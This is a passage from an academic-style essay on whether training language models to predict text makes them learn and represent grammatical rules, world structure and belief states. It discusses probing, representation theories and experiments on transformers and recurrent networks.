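Training lowers the loss on a particular sample of text, which differs from the distribution *p*. Most contexts of twenty words or so occur only once in a training set, so the word that followed has a probability of one in the sample and every other word has a probability of zero. A model that memorised the sample would have a training loss well below the entropy H(*p*), without having learned that "are" is 97 percent likely after "The keys to the cabinet". Step 2 is therefore safer as a claim about the outcome of training, namely that the model predicts text it has not seen.

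Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give a small example of how data limit what a model learns. They divided the range of heights in sine waves into equal bins, treated each bin as a separate token, and trained transformers on the resulting sequences. Each token's vector starts out random, so the model has no initial information that bin 40 is next to bin 41 and can learn this only from which tokens follow which. To test how well it had learned the bins' positions, they tried to recover each bin's true height from a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when the recovery is perfect. With just 10,000 training tokens, the fit improved at first and then got worse as the model began to overfit.

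Over a range of small models, the error in this map followed a simple law, where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *D*<sup>−1.15</sup> × *V*<sup>1.33</sup>

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality. With more bins, each token is rarer, so the model has fewer chances to learn its place in the order. Knowing the order would help prediction in every case, but the models learned it only to the extent that they had enough data.

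Rarity matters in language too, especially when one context is much rarer than the one it might be merged with. If only one in a hundred of the cabinet contexts has the plural "keys", a model that merges them does best by giving "are" a probability of about 0.04 in both. That is far too low for the plural, but merging now adds only 0.045 bits to the average loss, down from 0.81.

The first of two replies is that training sets are huge. Llama 3.1's training text has 15 trillion tokens, so something that occurs once in 10,000 tokens occurs 1.5 billion times. There are plenty of examples, although training pushes the model less strongly to learn such a fact than to learn more common ones, which compete for the same weights. For a construction that occurs once in ten billion tokens, the model would see about 1,500 examples, and getting them right would barely reduce its loss.

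The other reply is that the model doesn't have to learn each pair of contexts separately. An attention head that carries the subject's number to the verb works for "the keys to the cabinet", "the roses in the vase" and any other phrase with this structure. Suppose verbs after such phrases make up one token in 500, and getting one wrong adds the same loss as before. A single mechanism that handles them all then reduces the loss by 0.0016 bits per token, twenty times as much as learning the cabinet pair alone. This is probably a large part of why models learn agreement so well. But the reply assumes that the simplest mechanism for the common cases is the general rule, when it may be a shortcut.

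### A shortcut or a rule: forming questions

To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. Two rules produce this result. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the hierarchical rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Chomsky argued that children rarely if ever hear sentences that would show which rule is right, yet always choose the hierarchical one, and concluded that they must have an innate constraint.

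McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether networks without such a constraint would also learn the same rule. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sentences and to turn them into questions, using 120,000 sentences from a small fragment of English. The training included repeating every type of sentence, but it left out questions made from sentences with a relative clause on the subject, the only type for which the rules give different results. They tested 1,200 networks in total, with 100 random starting points for each of six architectures on each of two versions of the language.

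On new sentences of the types they were trained on, five of the six architectures got over 94 percent exactly right. On the withheld type, even the best architecture got only about 13 percent of the questions right, so McCoy and colleagues looked at just the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart. Most of the networks with the more successful recurrent designs began with the first auxiliary, as the linear rule requires. One architecture, a gated recurrent unit with attention, began with the main auxiliary much more often. But in its full questions, it often put the second auxiliary at the front and then deleted the first instead of the second, an error that researchers had never observed in children and that no hierarchical rule would produce.

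All six architectures were more likely to choose the main auxiliary in the version of the language that had subject–verb agreement. This fits step 1, since agreement makes the hierarchy matter to more of the words. But the networks' initial weights also mattered. Most networks of one architecture followed the linear rule, while one followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. McCoy and colleagues could also identify the main auxiliary from the internal states of many networks that moved the wrong one, so those networks distinguished the main auxiliary but did not use that distinction to form the question.

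At first, transformers seemed to do no better. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained them to map an input sentence to an output sentence, as McCoy and colleagues had done, and found that they also tended to follow the linear rule. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, suspected that the training objective was responsible. They compared five objectives on a dataset that McCoy and colleagues had published in 2020, which has 100,000 examples and the same gap in the questions. Ordinary language modelling trains the model to predict every token, including those in the input sentence, whereas the loss for the mapping objective counts only the words of the output sentence.

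All five objectives led to nearly perfect scores on familiar types of question. On the withheld type, language modelling averaged 76 percent over five runs. Ahuja and colleagues varied the size and shape of the network for the other objectives, and the best result was 60 percent. Recurrent networks also switched to the hierarchical rule when trained as language models.

Ahuja and colleagues think the reason is simplicity. A single linear rule is simpler than a hierarchical one, but a model that predicts every word has to capture all the dependencies in a sentence, and a hierarchical grammar may do this more compactly. They scored hierarchical and linear grammars for several datasets with a Bayesian measure that rewards both fit and simplicity. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, but did not in a case where the linear grammar scored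 higher.

Futrell and Mahowald cite the two experiments as progress from a linear shortcut to the right generalisation. That is a fair summary of the trend, but it leaves out the one recurrent architecture that already preferred the hierarchical rule in 2018. The 76 percent is also an average over runs on the same data, some of which reached 100 percent while others did much worse.

The linear rule also persisted in the successful models. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that scored 30 percent on the withheld questions and removed some of its attention heads. Removing one set of heads raised the score to 100 percent. Removing another lowered it to zero, the score the linear rule would produce, though the model still answered the familiar questions perfectly. They could detect both subnetworks, the hierarchical and the linear, for most of training. When they added 10,000 examples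 that only the hierarchical rule could explain, they could no longer find the linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 settings of their search.

This last result is the most relevant to large language models. When the training text contains sentences that separate a rule from a shortcut, the shortcut raises the loss, so training pushes the model away from it. Trillions of tokens of English almost certainly contain many questions whose subjects include relative clauses. But if no sentences in the text separate the rule from the shortcut, both have the same loss, and the argument from prediction doesn't guarantee which one the model learns. That depends on the architecture, the objective and even the random starting point.

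### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a gap between predicting accurately and learning general laws, using a case where the laws are known exactly. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws, turned the positions into tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

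Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), where *m*<sub>1</sub> is one of the masses. Other samples gave different formulas that also made no physical sense. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law.

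The reconstructed argument would predict part of this failure. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, and in these simulations the planets do not pull on one another. A heavy planet and a light one on the same orbit therefore produce almost the same sequence of positions, although the forces on them differ. They are close to predictively equivalent, so a model can predict positions well without distinguishing them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did badly on our solar system, even after Vafa and colleagues had given it one percent of the true forces there.

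Liu and colleagues followed up the experiment with simpler orbits and found that the result depended on how much of the past the model could use. They gave their transformers coordinates instead of tokens, because the original model's vectors for the position tokens had formed only a rough map of space (R² of about 0.86). When the model could use 100 positions, they could recover the dimensions of the elliptical orbit from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). They call the first model Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model predicted better over long stretches.

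In these simpler simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, so both models had enough information to calculate it. Accurate prediction didn't determine which intermediate quantity the model would compute.

The simplest experiment by Vafa and colleagues directly involves predictive equivalence. A walker moves along a line of five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. At each end, the step off the line is illegal. All three moves are legal and equally likely from each of the three middle positions, so these positions have the same next-token distribution. They differ in which longer sequences are legal. For example, the walker can take two steps left in a row from the third position but not from the second.

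The transformer's top prediction was always legal. Vafa and colleagues then gave each position a random label, trained the model further on a few labelled sequences, and checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences that ended in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.48. It also tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves as alike. Models trained on the board game Othello showed the same tendency. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

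This is all consistent with step 3. A walker model that predicts correctly must distinguish the second and third positions somewhere, even if only by storing the list of past moves. But a distinction that matters only for later tokens may have little influence on what the model learns next. The argument therefore doesn't show that a language model that predicts well will apply a grammatical fact to new tasks.

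### Theorems about capable agents

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that success at a task requires a model of the world. The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often quote it as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that it shows something weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed assignment of responses to states as a model. The response could be the same for every state, so a program that follows every context with "the" would count as a model of English.

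Richens and colleagues prove something more informative, for agents that can reach many different goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another, and with fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices alone, one can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

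√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best success rate on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.11. To lower this limit to 0.011, the agent must do as well on goals of up to about 5,000 steps.

In the proof, the agent must commit at the start to one of two goals, either that the action leads to the chosen state at most *k* times in *n* attempts or that it does so more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. If, with 100 attempts, its choice switches at around *k* = 30 as *k* increases, the probability that the action leads to that state must be about 0.3.

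Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for agents that only have to achieve an immediate result. Even optimal choices by such an agent reveal nothing about the probabilities. This second theorem does not apply to language models, even though they predict one token at a time. An agent of this kind reveals only which action it takes, whereas a language model outputs the probabilities themselves, and the loss penalises every error in them.

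*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also covers such agents, and requires only that they do well on average. One of its results is very close to step 3. An agent remembers something about its history and bets on whether some future event will happen. Its regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it misses. Suppose its memory is the same after two histories, but the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. Then its average regret over the two histories is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). In the cabinet example, with bets on a plural verb, γ is 0.47, so an agent whose memory is the same after both contexts has an average regret of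 at least 48 percent.

This is the same reasoning as in the loss calculation, but with bets instead of bits. Nayebi also shows that even perfect choices on such bets don't in general reveal the probabilities, because a bettor only needs to know whether each probability is above or below one half. Revealing them requires bets at many different odds. The ordinary training loss of a language model is a stricter test, because only the right probabilities minimise it.

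These theorems are about agents that face families of tasks, but a language model in pretraining has only one task. If we treat each prediction as a small bet, Nayebi's memory result applies loosely, but it adds little to the direct argument and has the same limits. As Nayebi says, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. For a text predictor, those are states that differ only in facts that never affect the text.

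Nayebi also gives conditions under which two successful agents must end up with equivalent memories. If the regret of both shrinks towards zero on the same bets, and both remember nothing beyond what the clear-cut bets require, then they draw exactly the same distinctions among the histories on which they have been tested. Each one's memory can be translated into the other's without loss, but the two may use different codes. One agent might store 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, while the other does the reverse. A transformer doesn't meet the second condition, at least if one counts its whole state, because it keeps a vector for every word it has read, whether or not any later prediction depends on it.

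## When information inside a model counts as representation

Even an untrained transformer is in different states after "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", so this difference alone doesn't show that a model represents the subject's number. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the same holds for the last vector on its own. In a left-to-right transformer, any two different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. ("Almost surely" means with probability one, given that the initial weights are random. Mathematicians call a function injective if different inputs always give different outputs.)

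### Information that every transformer has

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two texts' last vectors as a function of the model's weights. The operations in a transformer are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so this distance is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A point chosen at random on the sheet has probability zero of lying on the curve. The proof therefore only requires one setting of the weights that separates the two texts, meaning that it gives them different last vectors. If the texts differ in their last token, weights that pass that token's starting vector through unchanged separate them. If they differ earlier, an attention head can put almost all its weight on the first position where they differ and copy the token from there. Random initial weights therefore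 separate any two different texts with probability one, and since there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, they also separate all of those texts with probability one.

Training doesn't undo this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into one with no volume, except at points that have probability zero. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact numbers. Rounding the weights or giving two tokens the same starting vector could produce collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of tests on six language models and found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the vectors at one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed vector, then does the same at each later position.

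The theorem therefore weakens even the more demanding version of the argument from prediction, which concerns the last position. An untrained model's attention weights are random but positive, so a trace of "keys" or "key" still reaches "cabinet".

It follows that the last vector settles every fact that the text settles. The mutual information between two variables is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If the text settles whether the subject is plural, no uncertainty remains given the vector, so the vector has all the information there is. The same goes for whether the number of letters in the text is prime. In this sense, the architecture guarantees linguistic information and the training data have nothing to do with it.

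*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a view on which this would be enough. The view, which is fairly common in machine learning, is that a state represents anything on which it statistically depends. On this view, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The definition is convenient for some mathematical purposes, but if Klein's guarantee meant only this, it would be true of a network with random weights.

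### Usable information and misleading probes

Training changes how easily the later layers can extract the information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a definition from 2020 that makes this precise. One first chooses a family of readers, V, such as all the readers that take a weighted sum of a vector's entries and turn it into a probability. The usable information that a vector *Z* provides about a property *Y* is

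I<sub>V</sub>(Z → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | Z)

The first term is the lowest average loss any reader in V can achieve when guessing *Y* without the vector, and the second is the lowest any reader in V can achieve with the vector.

No weighted sum of the two switches described earlier reveals whether exactly one is on. If each switch is on half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about the answer. The switches determine the answer, so they contain the full bit of information. But a linear reader can do no better than predict 50 percent every time, so the usable information is zero. If a layer adds a third number, which is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, the usable information rises to one bit. The total information stays the same, since processing can't add information that the input lacked. Baker and colleagues give the example of vision. The signals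 leaving the retina already contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear reader can extract it only after several more stages of processing.

Under this definition, one guarantee does depend on training. A transformer's final step is itself a linear reader, which computes a score for each token as a weighted sum of the entries in the final vector. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The score for "are" minus the score for "is" is also a weighted sum, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model has learned the correct probabilities in the cabinet example, 0.97 and 0.03, this difference is about 3.5 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −3.5 after "The key to the cabinet" (in natural logarithms). So in these contexts the subject's number must be linearly decodable from the final vector of a model that predicts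 well. There is no such guarantee for a model with random weights. However, the guarantee covers only facts that affect the next token, and this weighted sum could equally be described as a prediction of "are" rather than a representation of the subject's number.

To find out what is decodable elsewhere in a network, researchers train probes, small models that read a property off another model's activations. Because of injectivity, a powerful enough probe could recover the whole text and compute the property itself, so a probe's success can be misleading. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe this possibility for a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But a powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves, learned the rules of Othello during its own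 training, and calculated the board, even if the transformer had never done so.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to check whether a probe finds a property in a model's representations or learns it during its own training. They gave each word a fixed random label, such as 7 for "cabinet", and trained probes to predict the labels. A language model can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them correctly has memorised them. A good probe should do well on the real linguistic property and badly on the control task, but several popular probes did well on both.

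The next year, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for weak probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the vectors contain, they argued, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. But if different sentences always have different vectors, the vectors contain just as much information as the sentence itself, and measuring it teaches us nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume this condition, which Nikolaou and colleagues have now proved for left-to-right transformers.

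Usable information avoids Pimentel's problem because it depends on the model, but it also depends on the choice of reader. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists often choose linear readers as a stand-in for the next brain area. A linear reader may be too limited, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too powerful, since each neuron connects to only a few others. In a transformer, attention heads and the small networks in each layer begin by taking weighted sums of the vector's entries, so a linear reader is at least a sensible place to start.

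But a probe may find information that the later layers could use but don't. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this a main limitation of the method. For example, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports that a linear probe could tell with over 90 percent accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause, in every layer of BERT above the starting vectors, although this information affected BERT's behaviour only in the middle layers.

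### Use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each criterion with an experiment. A successful probe is evidence that an activation carries information about a property. If removing that information makes the model worse at a task, this is evidence that the model uses it. If moving the activation towards the correct value fixes a mistake the model made, this is evidence that the activation had misrepresented the property.

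Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The information about the subject's number may never have reached the last position, or it may have arrived with the wrong value. If a probe decodes "plural" at that position, and moving the activation towards "singular" makes the model predict "is", the information probably arrived with the wrong value.

Information counts as representation only if the model uses the information itself. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto isn't using the map's information. Similarly, damaging an activation may make a model worse at agreement for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes that an intervention may be incomplete, so that the model can still recover the property, or unselective,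 so that most of its effect comes from damage to other properties. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) tries to avoid such problems by pairing the intervention with a task that a model can perform only by using the property.

Misrepresentation is the hardest criterion to apply. Suppose a state is active after both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets". The state is wrong the second time if it represents that the subject is plural, but right both times if it represents that there is a plural noun nearby. Measuring the information it carries can't show which of these it represents. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a brain area that responds to faces, and perhaps also to electrical sockets that look like faces. Its response to a socket is an error only if the area's function is to detect people.

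Yetman thinks that defining the job by success at a task ties representation too closely to success. A person who consistently reads a map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time, but still has a map. Yetman requires only that the information enable robust behaviour, which continues when conditions change slightly. The map example is convincing, but robustness doesn't settle what the state in the cabinet example represents, since a model could respond just as robustly to nearby plural nouns.

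Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter requirement, at least for the kind of representation that theories of cognition try to explain. A system's error must be a failure by the standards of its own organisation, not just to an outside observer, so a wrong verb that only a human reader notices would not be enough.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

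The distinction between carrying information and using it has a counterpart for rules. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark. One teaches boys English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and the other uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so both fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it describes it truly, and guides behavior if it helps cause it. He held that a rule can guide only someone who is able to state it.

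Chomsky held that speakers also follow rules they can't state. Quine wanted to know what evidence could show this. Suppose two grammars generate the same strings, but one divides the string ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. What would make one of these grammars the native speaker's own? Asking speakers which division is right doesn't help, since the linguist doesn't yet know what the question means. Quine thought the transformations or inferences that speakers are disposed to accept might provide evidence, but he wanted the criteria spelled out first.

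Language models are a strange case by Quine's standard because a chatbot can state the rule for subject–verb agreement, but the statement may play no part in how it chooses verbs. For such systems, only the causal requirement is of much use. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) develops a causal account that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. In Davies's sense, tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than conforming to it, but does not require the rule to be written down somewhere in the system.

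Davies sets three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Where several input–output pairs share a pattern in meaning, a common internal cause must produce all of them. Finally, a property shared by those inputs must trigger that cause. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If the network has memorised each sentence separately, changing one of its internal connections will change one answer, whereas if a single mechanism handles them all, changing that mechanism will change every answer about where the tower is. Budding therefore replies to Quine that two networks can behave identically and still differ in a way that experiments can detect.

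Davies himself denied that neural networks of the usual kind could have tacit knowledge, because they fail the third condition. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" are slightly different, so they may not share a single property. Budding replies that the activations only need to be close enough together for the network to process them in the same way. This change seems reasonable, since the condition is meant to ensure common processing.

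Budding cites a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence that some language models meet the second condition. They edited the weights of one layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the edit had reached a common cause. But Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other layers worked about as well, so the Meng team's method for locating the fact may not have found where the model stores it.

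That evidence is about facts. The closest parallel for grammar is an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who removed attention heads from a network and found that it followed either the hierarchical or the linear rule for questions, depending on which heads they removed. So Quine's question can have an answer for a neural network, but it may have none when a single mechanism would implement two grammars equally well, such as grammars that differ only in how a linguist draws the tree.

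### Language, corpus or world

Even if a state plays the right causal role, we still need to determine what it represents. According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, usually with further conditions. According to structural theories, states represent things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as on a map. In teleological theories, what a state represents depends on what the state, or the mechanism that produces it, was selected to do.

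Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions from all these theories. Probes show that activations carry information. The vectors for colour words are arranged somewhat as people perceive the colours, which gives a structural match. Training also involves selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce the loss, much as evolution keeps traits that help an animal survive. Training doesn't rely on random mutation, but they don't think this matters, because both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They concede that a Roomba robot vacuum may also meet some of the conditions to some degree.

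Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is more cautious, because structural matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. A match counts as representation only if the system exploits it, which means that the system's processing is sensitive to the relations among its states and its success depends on how well those relations match the thing represented. The colours may fail the second condition, because people use the words "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that reflect what the colours look like. A model might therefore exploit only the match with the text, and the match with the colours would be a side effect.

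What counts as success depends on how a model was trained. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A base model that still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" succeeds by the standard of pretraining, because that is still what people write. A chatbot trained further on human ratings fails if it gives the same answer, because its training selected for true answers. But the standard for success doesn't settle what the base model's internal states represent. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, a model might first represent the true capital and then produce a different answer.

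Williams suggests an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. Texts may pair Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with their capitals. Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to fit either the true capitals or the pairings in text, and see which change improves the model's predictions more. In a related 2023 study, Yida Chen and colleagues pushed activations away from a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming its country. They didn't test whether a match with text statistics would explain the decline better, and they scored the answers on factual accuracy, although the models had only been pretrained.

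The same method applies to grammar. Writers sometimes produce "The key to the cabinets are", and a model of text has to predict these slips. It might have one state for the number of the actual subject and a separate adjustment for how often writers go wrong when another noun intervenes. In that case the first state would be about the language, not just the corpus, since it would help prediction by being right about the subject even when the writer is wrong. Or the model might have only a blend of the two nouns' numbers, tuned to the frequency of each verb. Both designs could give the same probabilities, so good prediction doesn't guarantee the first. (If a language simply is the totality of its texts, as Mańczak held, there is less of a difference to look for.)

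A well-known objection is that a system trained only on text can't represent anything beyond the text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. They argue that the octopus can't know what "coconut" means because it has never come across a coconut. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that coconuts do affect the octopus indirectly, through what people write. They add that a representation doesn't have to be caused by the thing it represents. A barometer represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

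Whether or not this reply succeeds, the objection has little force against grammatical content, because the octopus has received the words "keys" and "are" many times, in order, even though it has never seen a coconut. The objection has more force against Klein's claim where it also covers facts about linguistic processing. How a reader recovers from misreading a sentence is a fact about the reader, and text is at most indirect evidence of it.

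### Does content depend on format?

Requiring that information be usable makes it harder to distinguish content from format. Suppose one network has a single switch that is on when the subject is plural. Another has a pair of switches, and the subject is plural when exactly one of them is on. Both contain the same bit of information, but a linear reader can extract it only from the first. If content is whatever a limited reader can extract, the two networks differ in content only because they differ in format. It would then make little sense to ask whether people and transformers represent the same fact in different formats.

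Almudévar and Ortega show that whether two representations count as similar depends on the power of the reader. Two that seem different with a weak reader may be equivalent with a stronger one. Baker and colleagues say that usability is always relative to a reader. For example, an encrypted file could be said to represent its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to use it.

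The best reply is that usability helps to determine whether a state has content for a system, but not which content it has. The relevant test is whether the rest of the system can use the state, not whether an experimenter can read it with a standard decoder applied to every system. If the second network's next layer can detect when exactly one switch is on, and the network therefore produces "are", then both networks represent that the subject is plural. In each, the state normally occurs with plural subjects, leads to plural verbs, and is wrong when the subject is singular, regardless of the number of switches. Similarly, a decimal and a binary adding machine can both represent thirty-seven, although they need different mechanisms to read their numerals.

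On this reply, content still depends partly on format. If the second network's next layer can read the pair of switches in short sentences but not in long ones, then the network represents the subject's number only in short sentences. The reply also implies that comparisons between people and models need care. The same linear probe may find a property in a transformer but not in a brain, or the reverse, even when each represents the property in a format that its own later stages can read.

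## Whether the data also fix the format

If two systems agree exactly on the probability of every continuation of every text, both must distinguish all contexts that call for different predictions, but they don't necessarily structure their representations alike. Researchers have mostly studied this question with artificial data, because when they write the program that generates the data, they know exactly what an ideal predictor would need.

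### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, as in 011010010. The process has three hidden states. State A emits the 0, state B emits the 1, and state C emits the random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point can't tell which state the process is in. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities they assign to A, B and C, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) before reading any bits.

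Each new token changes the belief state by a fixed rule. If η is the current belief state and *x* is the token, the new belief state is

η′ = η*T*<sup>(x)</sup> / (η*T*<sup>(x)</sup>**1**)

This formula applies Bayes' rule once per token. *T*<sup>(x)</sup> is a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability that a process in the first state emits *x* and moves to the second. Multiplying η by this table gives, for each hidden state, the probability that the process emits *x* and moves to that state. The denominator adds up these probabilities (**1** is a column of ones), and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

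Suppose the first token is 1. State A never emits a 1, so it contributes nothing. State B always emits a 1 and then moves to C, so C receives 1/3. State C emits a 1 half the time and then moves to A, so A receives 1/6. The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next token is 0, the same steps give (1/2, 1/2, 0). An observer who had read 01 instead of 10 would have reached (0, 0, 1) and would be certain that the random bit comes next.

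After either 10 or 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the token after that must be 1 when the context was 10 and 0 when it was 01. A predictor that merged the two contexts would predict the next token just as well, but not the one after it. Training on the next token alone can therefore lead a model to keep information about later ones.

This process has seven belief states, including the three in which the observer is certain. A program could store the current state as three probabilities and apply the update rule. Another program could number the states from 1 to 7 and use a table to look up the next state's number and the probability of each token. Both would predict perfectly, but their formats differ. Two lists of probabilities can be meaningfully averaged, and so can the distance between them be measured. The second program's numbers are arbitrary labels,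 so the average of 2 and 6 means nothing. The data determine which contexts the predictor has to distinguish, but not whether it represents them as lists of probabilities or as arbitrary labels.

The data don't fully determine the hidden states either. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of hidden states and tables can generate the same sequences, much as weakly equivalent grammars generate the same sentences. The sequences do determine how probable each possible future is after each context. Shai and colleagues therefore expect a transformer to represent beliefs about the smallest generator that reproduces those probabilities.

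### Belief states in small transformers

To test this, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues took the 64 numbers in the transformer's last residual-stream vector for every possible input, and used linear regression to find the weighted sums that best matched the three probabilities. When they plotted these sums, the fractal appeared.

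A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that means little, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which suggests it did not come from the architecture alone. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data also recovered the pattern in the other 80 percent. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which context went with which point, the regression placed every context at the centre of the triangle.

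Part of this result has a simpler explanation. In this process, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state. The log ratios of those probabilities are linearly decodable from the last vector of any good predictor, so much of the geometry might be there only to predict the next token.

A second process rules this out. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An observer of this process can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues couldn't recover the belief states from any single layer, including the last, but they could from the activations of all the layers joined together. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R²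 of 0.31). The comparison favours belief states somewhat, because the regression was fitted to find them, but the regression could not have separated contexts that the activations had merged.

The theory of prediction entails only part of this. An optimal predictor has to distinguish contexts with different futures, but a transformer, unlike a recurrent network, could keep that distinction at earlier positions. So the theory does not entail that belief states are represented at the current position, where Shai and colleagues found them, or that they are represented linearly. Shai and colleagues report that Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, though training found a different solution.

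They also did not test whether the transformer applies anything like the update rule, or whether it uses the geometry at all. Their processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. For natural language, the belief states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold them only in compressed form.

### One joint belief or several separate ones

Suppose two independent processes each have three hidden states. An observer could keep one table of nine probabilities, one for each combination of states, or two lists of three, one for each process. Because the processes are independent, multiplying the entries of the lists gives back the table, so the two options carry the same information. But revising the belief about one process changes only one of the lists, while it changes every entry in the table.

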